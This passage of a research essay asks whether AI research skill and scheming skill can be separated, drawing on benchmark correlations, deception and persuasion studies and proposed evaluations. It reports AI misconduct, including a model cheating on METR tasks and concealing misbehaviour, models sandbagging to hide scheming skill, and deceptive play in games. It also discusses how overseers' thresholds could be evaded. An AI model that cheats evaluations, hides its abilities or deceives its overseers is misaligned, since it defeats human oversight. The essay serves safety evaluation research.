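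$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

which is −0.25 for five benchmarks. The average that Krakauer found is therefore about what five interchangeable tests would give. The individual correlations ran from −0.80 to 0.59, which is probably too wide a range to be chance, so some benchmarks do seem to cluster. That still does not show that getting better at one makes a model worse at another.

The same caution applies to Epoch AI's second component. Any component uncorrelated with an all-positive first component must have some negative weights. The weights show that Claude models were worse at advanced maths than their overall level would suggest, but they could still be better at it than most other models.

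For *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose 13 tests that psychologists designed to measure different things in people, such as memory, attention, confidence and social reasoning. They gave text versions of these tests to 54 open-weight models from 23 families. The first component accounted for 39 per cent of the variance, a smaller share than in ordinary benchmarks, so how general a model's ability looks depends a good deal on what researchers choose to test.

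Hou and colleagues then sorted the tests into five groups by the ability that psychologists associate with them. If those abilities were distinct in models, knowing a model's scores on the other tests in a group should improve predictions of its score on the remaining one. Including those scores reduced the prediction error by 3 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and about 15 per cent of random groupings did at least as well. A simulation suggested that the comparison with random groupings would usually have detected grouping as strong as that in humans. This is some evidence that human categories do not fit models well, but the analysis covered all five groups together and cannot show whether social reasoning is a distinct ability.

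### Release dates, ancestry and familiar tests

These studies share several problems with studies of human differences. Every study above compares systems with each other, and none changes one skill in a model to see how that affects another. The samples are also selected. Krakauer's table has scores for only 42 per cent of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, mostly taken from companies' own reports. If a company leaves out a weak result, it removes the kind of unevenness that would count against a general factor. A company that releases only models with a high average score could instead lower the correlations between scores, as happens when people are selected by their total score.

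Models also have problems that human samples have to a much smaller degree. The most obvious is that newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If nothing but release date connected the two benchmarks, they would still correlate at

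$$\sqrt{0.47 \times 0.72} \approx 0.58$$

When Krakauer removed a linear time trend from five benchmarks, the average correlation between them fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 tasks from a public leaderboard and argued that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for parameter count. When he controlled for parameter count, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In Hou and colleagues' sample, removing the effect of size lowered the first component's share of the variance from 39 to 27 per cent.

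In all three studies, some positive correlation remained after these corrections. It may reflect differences in training effort rather than a single ability, because parameter count and release date measure that effort only roughly. Two models of the same size and age may have cost very different amounts to train, and the more expensive one may be better at most tasks.

As with range restriction, whether to correct for these trends depends on the question. A forecast of whether next year's models will be better at both research and scheming should include the trends, because those models will probably be larger and cost more to train.

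Models also descend from one another, because anyone can download a model, train it a little more and publish the result under a new name. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. They note that many are adapted, merged or compressed versions of a few original models, which makes results look more precise than they are. If one original model happens to be good at both maths and coding, hundreds of its descendants may be too, and a study could count one coincidence hundreds of times. A study of human intelligence would have the same problem if it recruited large sets of near-identical siblings.

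A standard formula estimates how much information is lost. Suppose 600 models come from 20 originals, with 30 versions of each, and 90 per cent of the variation in scores lies between the originals. For estimating an average score, they are worth about as much as

$$\frac{600}{1 + 29 \times 0.9} \approx 22$$

independent models, and the loss for a correlation would be similar. Ilić and Gignac tried to limit this problem, but the last stage of their filtering compared models by name and size, so descendants of the same model with sufficiently different names could all have stayed in. Burnell and colleagues' 29 models included nine from OpenAI and eight from the company Cohere. A forecaster who wants to weigh results from models against human data should therefore count roughly independent families of models, and there may be only a few dozen.

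Even models with no common ancestor usually learn from much the same internet text. If one company collects more of that text or filters it better, its models may improve at chemistry, history and persuasion together, even if these skills have little else in common.

Developers train their models for the benchmarks that customers and competitors watch. A developer that trains its models for every well-known test will raise all their scores together. Schools also teach to the test, but few people who take an intelligence test have practised every part of it. Some models were also trained on the actual test questions, which can raise their scores on unrelated benchmarks for reasons other than ability.

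### The deep and contingent readings

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variance in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only improve that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

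A common cause that accounts for half the variance in each of two benchmark scores makes them correlate at 0.5, whatever the cause is. It could be a shared ability inside the model, or it could be how much the developer spent, divided evenly between the two skills. Scores look much the same in either case, so the two causes cannot be told apart from scores alone. When a developer puts more work into only the first skill, the second also improves if the cause is a shared ability, but not if it is spending.

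The best evidence for the deep reading is the early success of large language models. According to Epoch AI, models that had only learned to predict fairly unfiltered web text did better than specialised systems on many language tasks. Their developers had not worked on each task separately, so much of the improvement must have carried over from the general training. The high correlations between benchmarks in different categories also fit the deep reading, but they fit the contingent reading only if companies that spend more on one category also tend to spend more on the others.

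Specialised systems are evidence that abilities can be separate. The program AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. But it is weak evidence about today's language models, because its developers built it for a single game.

The Claude result is more relevant. Anthropic concentrated on models that write code and carry out long tasks. Without a similar investment in advanced maths, the models were not exceptional at it. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent reading and thinks developers' spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. Companies would have less reason to buy practice tasks for particular industries if general training improved everything equally. But these tasks could also improve other skills, which might be another reason to buy them.

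Burnell and colleagues found another sign that training can affect abilities differently. Models given extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). The comparison was observational, and the tuned models differed from the others in more than their training. Still, a single ability that governed performance on all tasks would not obviously produce correlations in opposite directions.

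Reality is probably somewhere between the two worlds, and training on one skill improves some others by different amounts. For research and scheming, those amounts matter more than the size of the first component. In a fully deep world, every improvement in research skill would also improve scheming skill. In a fully contingent world, scheming skill would improve only if developers trained it specifically, and few customers want a model that deceives its overseers. But customers want models that plan ahead, understand computer security and write persuasively, so developers could train most of the skills that scheming requires without meaning to train scheming.

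### A missing test

The full task lists of Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Hou and colleagues include no test of deception. Neither do the tasks that define Maimon and colleagues' eight factors or the benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's analysis. Krakauer's main batteries cover knowledge, maths, programming and science. Some tests in these studies and in Kearns's have names or subjects that sound close to deception, but they measure something else.

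| Study | Closest test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common falsehoods |
| Ilić and Gignac | Business ethics, marketing and computer security | Answer exam questions |
| Maimon and colleagues | CivilComments | Recognise abusive comments |
| Kearns | Web of lies | Solve a logic puzzle about who tells the truth |
| Hou and colleagues | False belief and recursive mindreading | Work out what characters in a story know or think |

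None of these tests requires a model to make a false story convincing or to hide its actions from someone who is checking. The studies therefore don't measure how research skill correlates with scheming skill, however strong their general factors are.

The mindreading tests come closest to measuring a component of scheming. On the false-belief stories, the models in Hou and colleagues' study averaged 77 per cent and people averaged 98 per cent. Between 16 and 34 of the 54 models answered every main question correctly, depending on how the researchers presented the questions, so even these simple scores partly reflect the format.

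Using such a test as a stand-in for scheming skill would not help much. Suppose mindreading correlates at $a$ with research skill and at $b$ with scheming skill. The correlation between research and scheming must then lie between

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.6, the range runs from −0.28 to 1. If both are 0.9, it runs from 0.62 to 1. The stand-in would therefore have to measure both skills extremely well to narrow the range much. Nobody can calculate $b$ without a test of scheming skill.

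Almost every benchmark so far has correlated positively with the others. A test of deception probably would too in a sample that runs from the weak models of 2019 to the strong ones of 2025, because a model that can barely write a paragraph is unlikely to deceive anyone. But the size of the correlation is harder to guess, and there are exceptions even among ordinary benchmarks. In Krakauer's data, scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, correlated at only 0.04, though the sample was small.

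Unlike the skills in these batteries, skill at deception is also something developers have little commercial reason to improve directly. That could make it useful for telling the deep and contingent worlds apart. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which models have not been trained to do, and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. But nobody outside a company knows exactly what its models have been trained to do. A strong correlation would favour the deep reading only if models had not already learned the component skills of deception from other tasks.

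## Measuring research skill and scheming skill in the same model

Researchers can't tell how closely research skill and scheming skill go together in AI models without testing the same models on both. Before choosing the tests, they can compare what the two skills require. If both require a particular ability, any system that does both well must have it, whatever the system is made of. This is the best argument that the skills are inseparable, and it doesn't rely on correlations between people.

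### What the two kinds of work require

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) follows Epoch AI in dividing AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results, and communicating. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists three requirements for strategic deception: situational awareness, goal-directed behaviour and theory of mind. A schemer must also keep a false story consistent and make plans that work while someone is watching.

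| Ability | Does research need it? | Does scheming need it? | Where the overlap comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long planning | Yes | For long schemes | The tasks |
| Debugging | Yes | For sabotage | The tasks |
| Experimental design | Yes | Yes, in reverse | The tasks |
| Judgement of results | Yes | Yes | The tasks |
| Modelling other agents | To work with people | Yes | Mostly how humans do research |
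| Knowing one's own situation | A little | Yes | Partly the subject of AI research |
| Consistent deception | No | Yes | Little overlap |
| Planning under observation | Rarely | Yes | Little overlap |

Because of their length, a research project and a scheme that each last several weeks both require a model to hold on to a goal, divide it into steps and change course when a step fails. But some schemes are short, such as planting one error in a file. That takes far less planning than a month of research, so a model could plan this kind of sabotage long before it could plan the research.

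Experimental design overlaps with scheming because both depend on what evidence shows. Suppose sound code passes a safety test 95 per cent of the time and sabotaged code passes 19 per cent of the time. The strength of a pass as evidence that the code is sound is

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sabotaged})} = \frac{0.95}{0.19} = 5$$

An overseer wants a test that makes this ratio large, and a saboteur wants sabotage that brings it close to 1, so both have to estimate the same two probabilities. Similarly, someone good at finding subtle bugs knows which bugs are hard to find. This helps with sabotage but hardly at all with lying about one's aims.

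Researchers also have to recognise when a promising result is wrong, just as schemers have to recognise when a plan is failing. Schemers probably need more reliable judgement, because a researcher can repeat a failed experiment but a schemer who gets caught may not get a second chance.

Human researchers think about other people's beliefs to divide up work, win funding and answer reviewers. Much of this comes from how people organise science. A program that tried changes to a training method and kept the ones that worked would not need to know what anyone believed. But as long as people direct the research, a system has to understand their requests and write reports they can follow. The skills needed for alignment research overlap more with those needed for scheming, because the subject includes how a model might mislead people.

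A chemist can do excellent work without thinking about their own situation. A model that does AI research has to learn how developers train, test and monitor models. The research does not require the model to realise that this applies to itself, but that is an easy inference for a system that is good at drawing conclusions.

Long-term deception has no close counterpart in research. A researcher may reason from a false assumption but can drop it when the argument is finished, whereas a liar has to keep the false story separate from the true one for as long as anyone might ask. A liar may also have to plan around a watcher who adapts. Outside computer security, most researchers never have to do this, because what they study, such as bacteria, doesn't change its behaviour in response to being observed.

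Even the overlap in planning is smaller for some kinds of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that improve a fixed score, such as how fast a small network trains, by trying many changes and keeping the best. Trial and error can partly replace foresight in this kind of work, but it is much less useful to a schemer, who can't try many lies on the same overseer. The case that research skill and scheming skill are inseparable is therefore strongest for open-ended research, where no automatic score shows which ideas worked.

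Scheming thus seems to need most of the abilities that open-ended research needs, plus two more. If it needed the shared abilities at the same level, research skill would develop first. But a short scheme may need them at a much lower level, so this analysis alone cannot establish which skill would develop first.

### Which threshold comes first

A developer needs to know whether some models will be good enough at research to be useful but still too poor at scheming to get past the overseers. The developer can't learn this from the correlation between the two skills, even if it is high.

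Suppose the two skills correlate at 0.8 across models, with bell-curve scores, and take the models exactly two standard deviations above average in research. In scheming they will be 1.6 standard deviations above average (2 × 0.8), with a spread of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. If overseers can catch any model less than one standard deviation above average, the share of these models they can catch is

$$P(\text{scheming} < 1 \mid \text{research} = 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{1 - 1.6}{0.6}\right) = \Phi(-1) \approx 0.16$$

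where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. So 16 per cent of these models would be useful for research and still catchable. Among all models at least two standard deviations above average in research, the figure is about 8 per cent.

| Correlation | Share below 1 in scheming, among models at exactly 2 in research |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 66% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 16% |
| 0.90 | 3% |
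| 0.95 | 0.2% |

One model in six may be enough for a developer who needs only one, provided that someone can identify it.

Even if research and scheming scores are perfectly correlated, models could become useful at research before or after they can beat the overseers, because adding the same number of points to every scheming score doesn't change the correlation. In this invented example, two developers each release four generations of models, with the same research scores. A research score of 60 is enough to be useful, and a scheming score of 60 is enough to beat the overseers.

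| Generation | Research, both developers | Scheming, developer A | Scheming, developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 100 |

The correlation between research skill and scheming skill is 1 for both developers. Developer A's third generation of models is its only one that can do useful research but cannot yet beat the overseers. Developer B's models can beat the overseers one generation before they can do useful research.

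The second threshold depends on the overseers as well as the model. If developer B improved its monitoring until a model needed a score of 90 to evade it, the third generation would be useful and overseers could still catch it scheming, even though the models and the correlation had not changed. Better monitoring would not raise the score a model needs to do useful research, because it does not make a maths problem harder.

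### Research skill in 2026

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person several days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

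These figures describe use inside a company, where researchers choose which tasks to give agents. If they choose only tasks they expect to go well, the success rate will be higher than on a fair sample of research tasks. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had concluded that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

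In the same month, Anthropic published a different kind of measure, an index that rates research tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and none was fully autonomous. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy assigned the ratings.

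The index measures how much work a company hands over, which can rise because managers have become more confident or the tools more convenient. A single percentage could also hide a line of research in which AI leads every step, so *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calls for automation levels for each category. AI's autonomy can vary widely between tasks. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly released model, nine people who had worked on the model rated AI's autonomy in 11 kinds of task on a five-level scale. They put running experiments at level 4 and designing the network and its learning algorithm at level 2.

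Kirgis and colleagues tested skill more directly, using two research questions from papers that were still unpublished. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in data that make a model unreliable. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use, separate credit for computing hardware and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

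They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing faulty hardware set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. They had also reviewed the literature, and the human authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable. But the agents dropped good ideas after small, weak tests and then kept to poor ones. On the first question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

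A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, failed in similar ways. Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to compare them with. Even so, AI systems have done much better on more structured work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a published result from its code and data, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

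The agents did worst at long-term planning and judging results, both of which a long scheme would also need. An agent that loses track of its instructions within six days would probably have trouble keeping up a cover story for that long. But it might still be capable of brief sabotage, which depends more on the engineering these agents already do well.

### Parts of scheming skill

Most tests of scheming skill cover one part at a time, and some of the clearest used models that newer ones have since outperformed. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested situational awareness by giving models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best model at the time, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. *From Hallucination to Scheming* cites other 2025 tests that found no concerning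 level of situational awareness but rapid improvement between model generations.

Hou and colleagues found that models did worse than people on false-belief stories, a test of theory of mind, but these stories require a model only to work out what a character believes. Changing what someone believes is harder. Thilo Hagendorff came closer to testing that in a 2024 paper, with short scenarios such as one in which a burglar asks where the valuables are. In simple cases, GPT-4 chose the misleading answer 99 per cent of the time. When the burglar expected a lie, misleading him took another step of reasoning, and GPT-4 managed it 71 per cent of the time, and only when prompted to reason step by step.

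In games, models have to sustain deception for longer. In 2025 Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had 18 models play a version of Among Us, in which secret impostors try to avoid being voted out by the rest of the crew. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, were comparatively much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. So even these two skills did not improve equally, though both depend on understanding what other players believe.

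The evidence on persuasion is newer and much larger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The 56 debaters included four world champions, and each had about eight hours of paid preparation. In a later experiment, AI also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did.

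The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had since been coached. The limited AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that the other side had lied.

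This result is worrying if an overseer has 14 minutes and trusts whoever is talking. But the participants had no reason to suspect a plot, and speed should matter less against an expert who can take a day to check each claim. The graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also received a lot of dense AI writing, which did not persuade them. Being able to flood a reader with claims may therefore contribute little to research or to scheming against careful people.

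*From Hallucination to Scheming* cites 2025 tests on evading oversight that found no concerning level of stealth. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, though it did so fairly overtly.

### Scores that depend on willingness

A test of deception can measure skill only if the model tries. Ignoring accidental successes,

$$\text{observed score} = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

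This mixes skill with willingness, as human questionnaires do, and it can reverse a correlation. In the invented table below, scheming skill is the percentage of serious attempts that succeed.

| Model | Research | Scheming skill | Attempts refused | Observed scheming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 0% | 30 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 70% | 21 |

In this example, research and scheming skill correlate perfectly, but research skill correlates at −0.87 with observed scheming scores because the better models refuse more often. An evaluator might conclude that a model can easily have one skill without the other. If every model instead refused half the time, the correlation with observed scores would be 1, but every scheming score would be half of what it should be. A dangerous model could then appear safely below the threshold.

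Evaluators can count refusals, but it is harder to detect a model that deliberately does badly, and the models best able to hide their scheming skill are the ones evaluators most need to find. Suppose a developer has 100 models that are good enough at research, and 16 of them really are poor at scheming. If 10 per cent of the other 84 successfully hide their skill, about 8 more will look poor at it. About a third of the models that the developer thinks it can safely use will then be skilled schemers.

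Caution can look like inability even when a model is not concealing what it can do. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did badly at recognising when a character in a story had said something tactless by mistake. Further tests suggested that it could work out what the characters knew but avoided committing to a conclusion.

Evaluators who want to find out whether a model tends to scheme would like it to believe that it isn't being tested. They may do better to tell it exactly what they want if they are measuring whether it can scheme. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation and showed them the grading criteria, because capable models are increasingly likely to notice a test anyway. *SchemeArena* (2026) separately records when agents scheme voluntarily and how well they scheme when given guidance. It also tests whether awareness of monitoring suppresses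 scheming. Its agents used models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and another model generated their tools' responses, so its scores may not apply to newer models in real computer systems.

Research scores have the same weakness, as METR found in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting flaws in the test or using methods the task forbids.

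| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a model honestly solves 50 of 100 tasks, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 71 per cent (50 out of 70) if the evaluator leaves those tasks out. If the model had tried every task honestly, it could have solved anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent, and these results can't determine where in that range it would fall. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it lost all the data for several long tasks. METR does not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the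 model was not far beyond the state of the art.

The way evaluators score cheating on research tests could by itself create a correlation between measured research skill and scheming skill, because a schemer could also use the ability to get around a test's rules. If cheating counts as success, models that are good at it get higher research scores, which pushes the correlation up, and counting it as failure has the opposite effect.

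Evaluators cannot fix this by subtracting a standard amount for each model, because the tendency to cheat varies with the setting. When Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a research question, it reported a negative result rather than inventing a positive one. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat.

Developers can lower a score too. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the frontier AI research abilities of the available version, Fable 5. If one company limits research ability and another limits deception, the two skills will seem separate when their models are compared, though the difference may come only from the safeguards.

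### A fair joint test

A fair test would give the same model versions both research and scheming tasks, at several levels of difficulty. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) already sorts its research tasks into four levels, from adapting established work to open-ended problems. For scheming, evaluators could vary the overseer, since deceiving a careless reader takes less skill than deceiving an expert.

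| Level | Research task | Overseer the model has to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adapt an established method | A layperson who suspects nothing |
| 2 | Combine several tools or methods | A layperson who knows that some accounts are false |
| 3 | Find a new approach with little guidance | An expert with time to check |
| 4 | Define and solve an open-ended problem | Several experts with automated monitoring |

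Level 3 research may not be as hard as level 3 deception. Evaluators could adjust the tasks until similar shares of skilled people succeeded at both, but a developer needs to know whether the research would be useful and whether the test's overseers resemble the real ones. Evaluators should set thresholds for both before they see any scores.

The research and scheming tests also need comparable elicitation. Kirgis and colleagues made trial runs, changed their instructions, raised the amount of reasoning and gave the agents an extra day. If their result were compared with a deception test that used one hastily written prompt, the model would look better at research than at scheming partly because of that work. Using the same supporting software for every model would also be unfair, since an earlier OpenAI model could not use the software that suited Claude. A better rule is to keep improving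 the set-up for each model and each skill until the scores stop rising.

Evaluators would tell the model that deception is allowed, run it in a closed environment, and where possible use a version without safeguards. METR had access to a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was presumably something like this. Evaluators would report refusals and cheating separately from skill. They could also use harmless settings to test the abilities that deception depends on, such as planning and understanding what other people believe. A model that does well on these tests but lies as badly as a small child may be performing below its ability.

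Overseers need to see honest work mixed in with the deceptive work. An overseer who flags 60 per cent of sabotaged projects but also 50 per cent of honest ones does little to distinguish them. The results should show how often each model succeeds at each level of both skills, so that a developer can see which threshold it has crossed. These results would not show whether training could raise one skill without the other.

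Evaluators have the least data on the hardest levels, which matter most. With 100 attempts at a task, they can estimate a success rate of 50 per cent to within about 10 percentage points. Kirgis and colleagues had two graded papers, both failures, which is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true success rate as high as 78 per cent. Bringing that limit below 10 per cent would take 29 failures in a row, at up to $3,000 each for model use alone. It would also take many more researchers willing to let an AI try their question before they publish the answer.

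## Changing a model to see whether the two skills separate

Researchers can test directly whether two skills are separable by changing one of them in a model and measuring both before and after. They can copy a model, alter the copy and compare it with the original, which nobody can do with a person. The table gives four approaches. Examining a model's internals doesn't change the model, but it can help explain what the interventions do.

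| What researchers do | If the skills are separable | If the skills are inseparable |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on research tasks alone | Research improves and scheming barely changes | Both improve |
| Leave text about deception out of the training data | Scheming is worse and research is not | Both are worse |
| Remove one skill from a trained model | The other skill survives | The other skill suffers too |
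| Look inside the model and test copies saved during training | Different components matter for each skill, and the skills may improve at different times | The same components matter for both, and the skills improve together |

In the closest published experiments, maths or programming usually stands in for research, and tests of social understanding or games of deception stand in for scheming.

### Training on one skill

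An experiment on selective training needs a control, because almost any extra training may teach a model to think for longer or to follow a test's format. Suppose research training raises a model's research score by 20 points and its deception score by 6, while training another copy on crosswords raises that copy's deception score by 5. Only 1 of the 6 points is then specific to research training, so the spillover is 0.05 points of deception per point of research, rather than the 0.3 we would calculate without the control.

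*Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared 18 openly released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Gains from training on maths and code carried over to other structured subjects but not to less structured ones such as law and finance. Training on the less structured subjects did help with the structured ones, so transfer can run mainly in one direction. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found even less transfer. Maths training helped with new maths problems, made little difference to code and science questions, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

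If deceiving people is more like law than algebra, these results suggest that training on the technical parts of research would not make a model much better at it. But *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other subjects helped more with subjects that were common in the model's original training text. Reinforcement learning seems largely to bring out abilities that a model already has. The original text probably includes a lot about lying, so research training might bring out some skill at deception too.

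Spillover also depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A developer therefore can't assume that spillover measured in another company's model will occur in its own.

Some companies release a model in two versions, one of which has been trained to reason at length before it answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared such pairs on theory of mind. The reasoning versions did better on ToMBench but worse on ToMATO in every pair, and they did worse in most comparisons on a third test. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. The spillover from reasoning to theory of mind can evidently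 be positive or negative depending on the test. Companies may have changed other things between the two versions, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the training tasks.

Selective training can mislead because a lower score does not always mean a lost ability. Cheng and colleagues model each answer as two steps, in which the model picks a strategy and then carries it out. In their idealised theory, training leaves the model choosing only among the strategies that its training problems favoured most, in the same proportions as before:

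$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{works}) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{favoured and works})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{favoured})}$$

Suppose a model predicts what someone will do next by calculating step by step 30 per cent of the time, looking for a similar case 20 per cent of the time, and imagining the person's point of view 50 per cent of the time. If only similar cases and imagining the point of view lead to right answers, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Maths training that made the model use only calculation and similar cases, in the same ratio as before, would cut its success rate to 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent, although it could still imagine a point of view if prompted. If calculation and similar cases were the strategies that worked, the same training would raise its success rate from 50 to 100 per cent.

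The real Qwen model did narrow its choices, using an average of 2.66 different strategies per question after maths training, compared with 3.24 before. But about 13 per cent of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 earlier attempts at the same question, so the change was not purely a narrowing. Allowing many attempts lets evaluators partly check whether a skill is lost or just unused. After training, the models often solved more problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries.

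Researchers have also trained models on deception and looked for effects elsewhere. *SPIRAL* (2025) had models play competitive games against themselves, including Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker that rewards bluffing. It reports that their reasoning habits carried over to maths. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the maths solutions. They calculated expected values in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions. The models seem to have learned some ordinary reasoning by practising bluffing, and they used the parts that were useful in maths.

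Skill at deception may transfer poorly, even to a new opponent. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on games in which some players hide their role. Training raised the model's win rate as a hidden player from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent against Gemma-3-27B but left it at 37.5 per cent against Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests that the model had learned to fool Gemma in particular. An experimenter who trained a model on research and tested its deception against only one overseer could therefore miss an improvement that another overseer would have revealed.

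### Leaving a subject out of the training text

To find out what a model loses when a subject is left out of its training data, researchers have to train at least two models from scratch, one with the subject and one without it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The stricter of their two filters removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main collection. The filtered models knew much less about the withheld topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

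A harder test is to withhold a subject that is closely related to others. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine while trying to keep biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered out individual tokens, so that the rest of each document could stay. The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

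The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model's output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. But the models were only slightly worse at biology and no worse at other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Medical and biological knowledge presumably correlate strongly across people, since doctors study both. The experiment shows that a developer can still produce a model with a good deal of biological knowledge and very little medical knowledge.

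Scheming would be much harder to filter out than medicine. Medical text has its own vocabulary, but deception appears in novels, court reports, football coverage and family anecdotes. If 2 per cent of a 500-billion-token collection involved deception and a filter caught 95 per cent of it, half a billion tokens would remain. Models can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scraps of it in English documents. They also point out that their filter detects knowledge of a subject, while a skill may depend on text that never mentions that skill.

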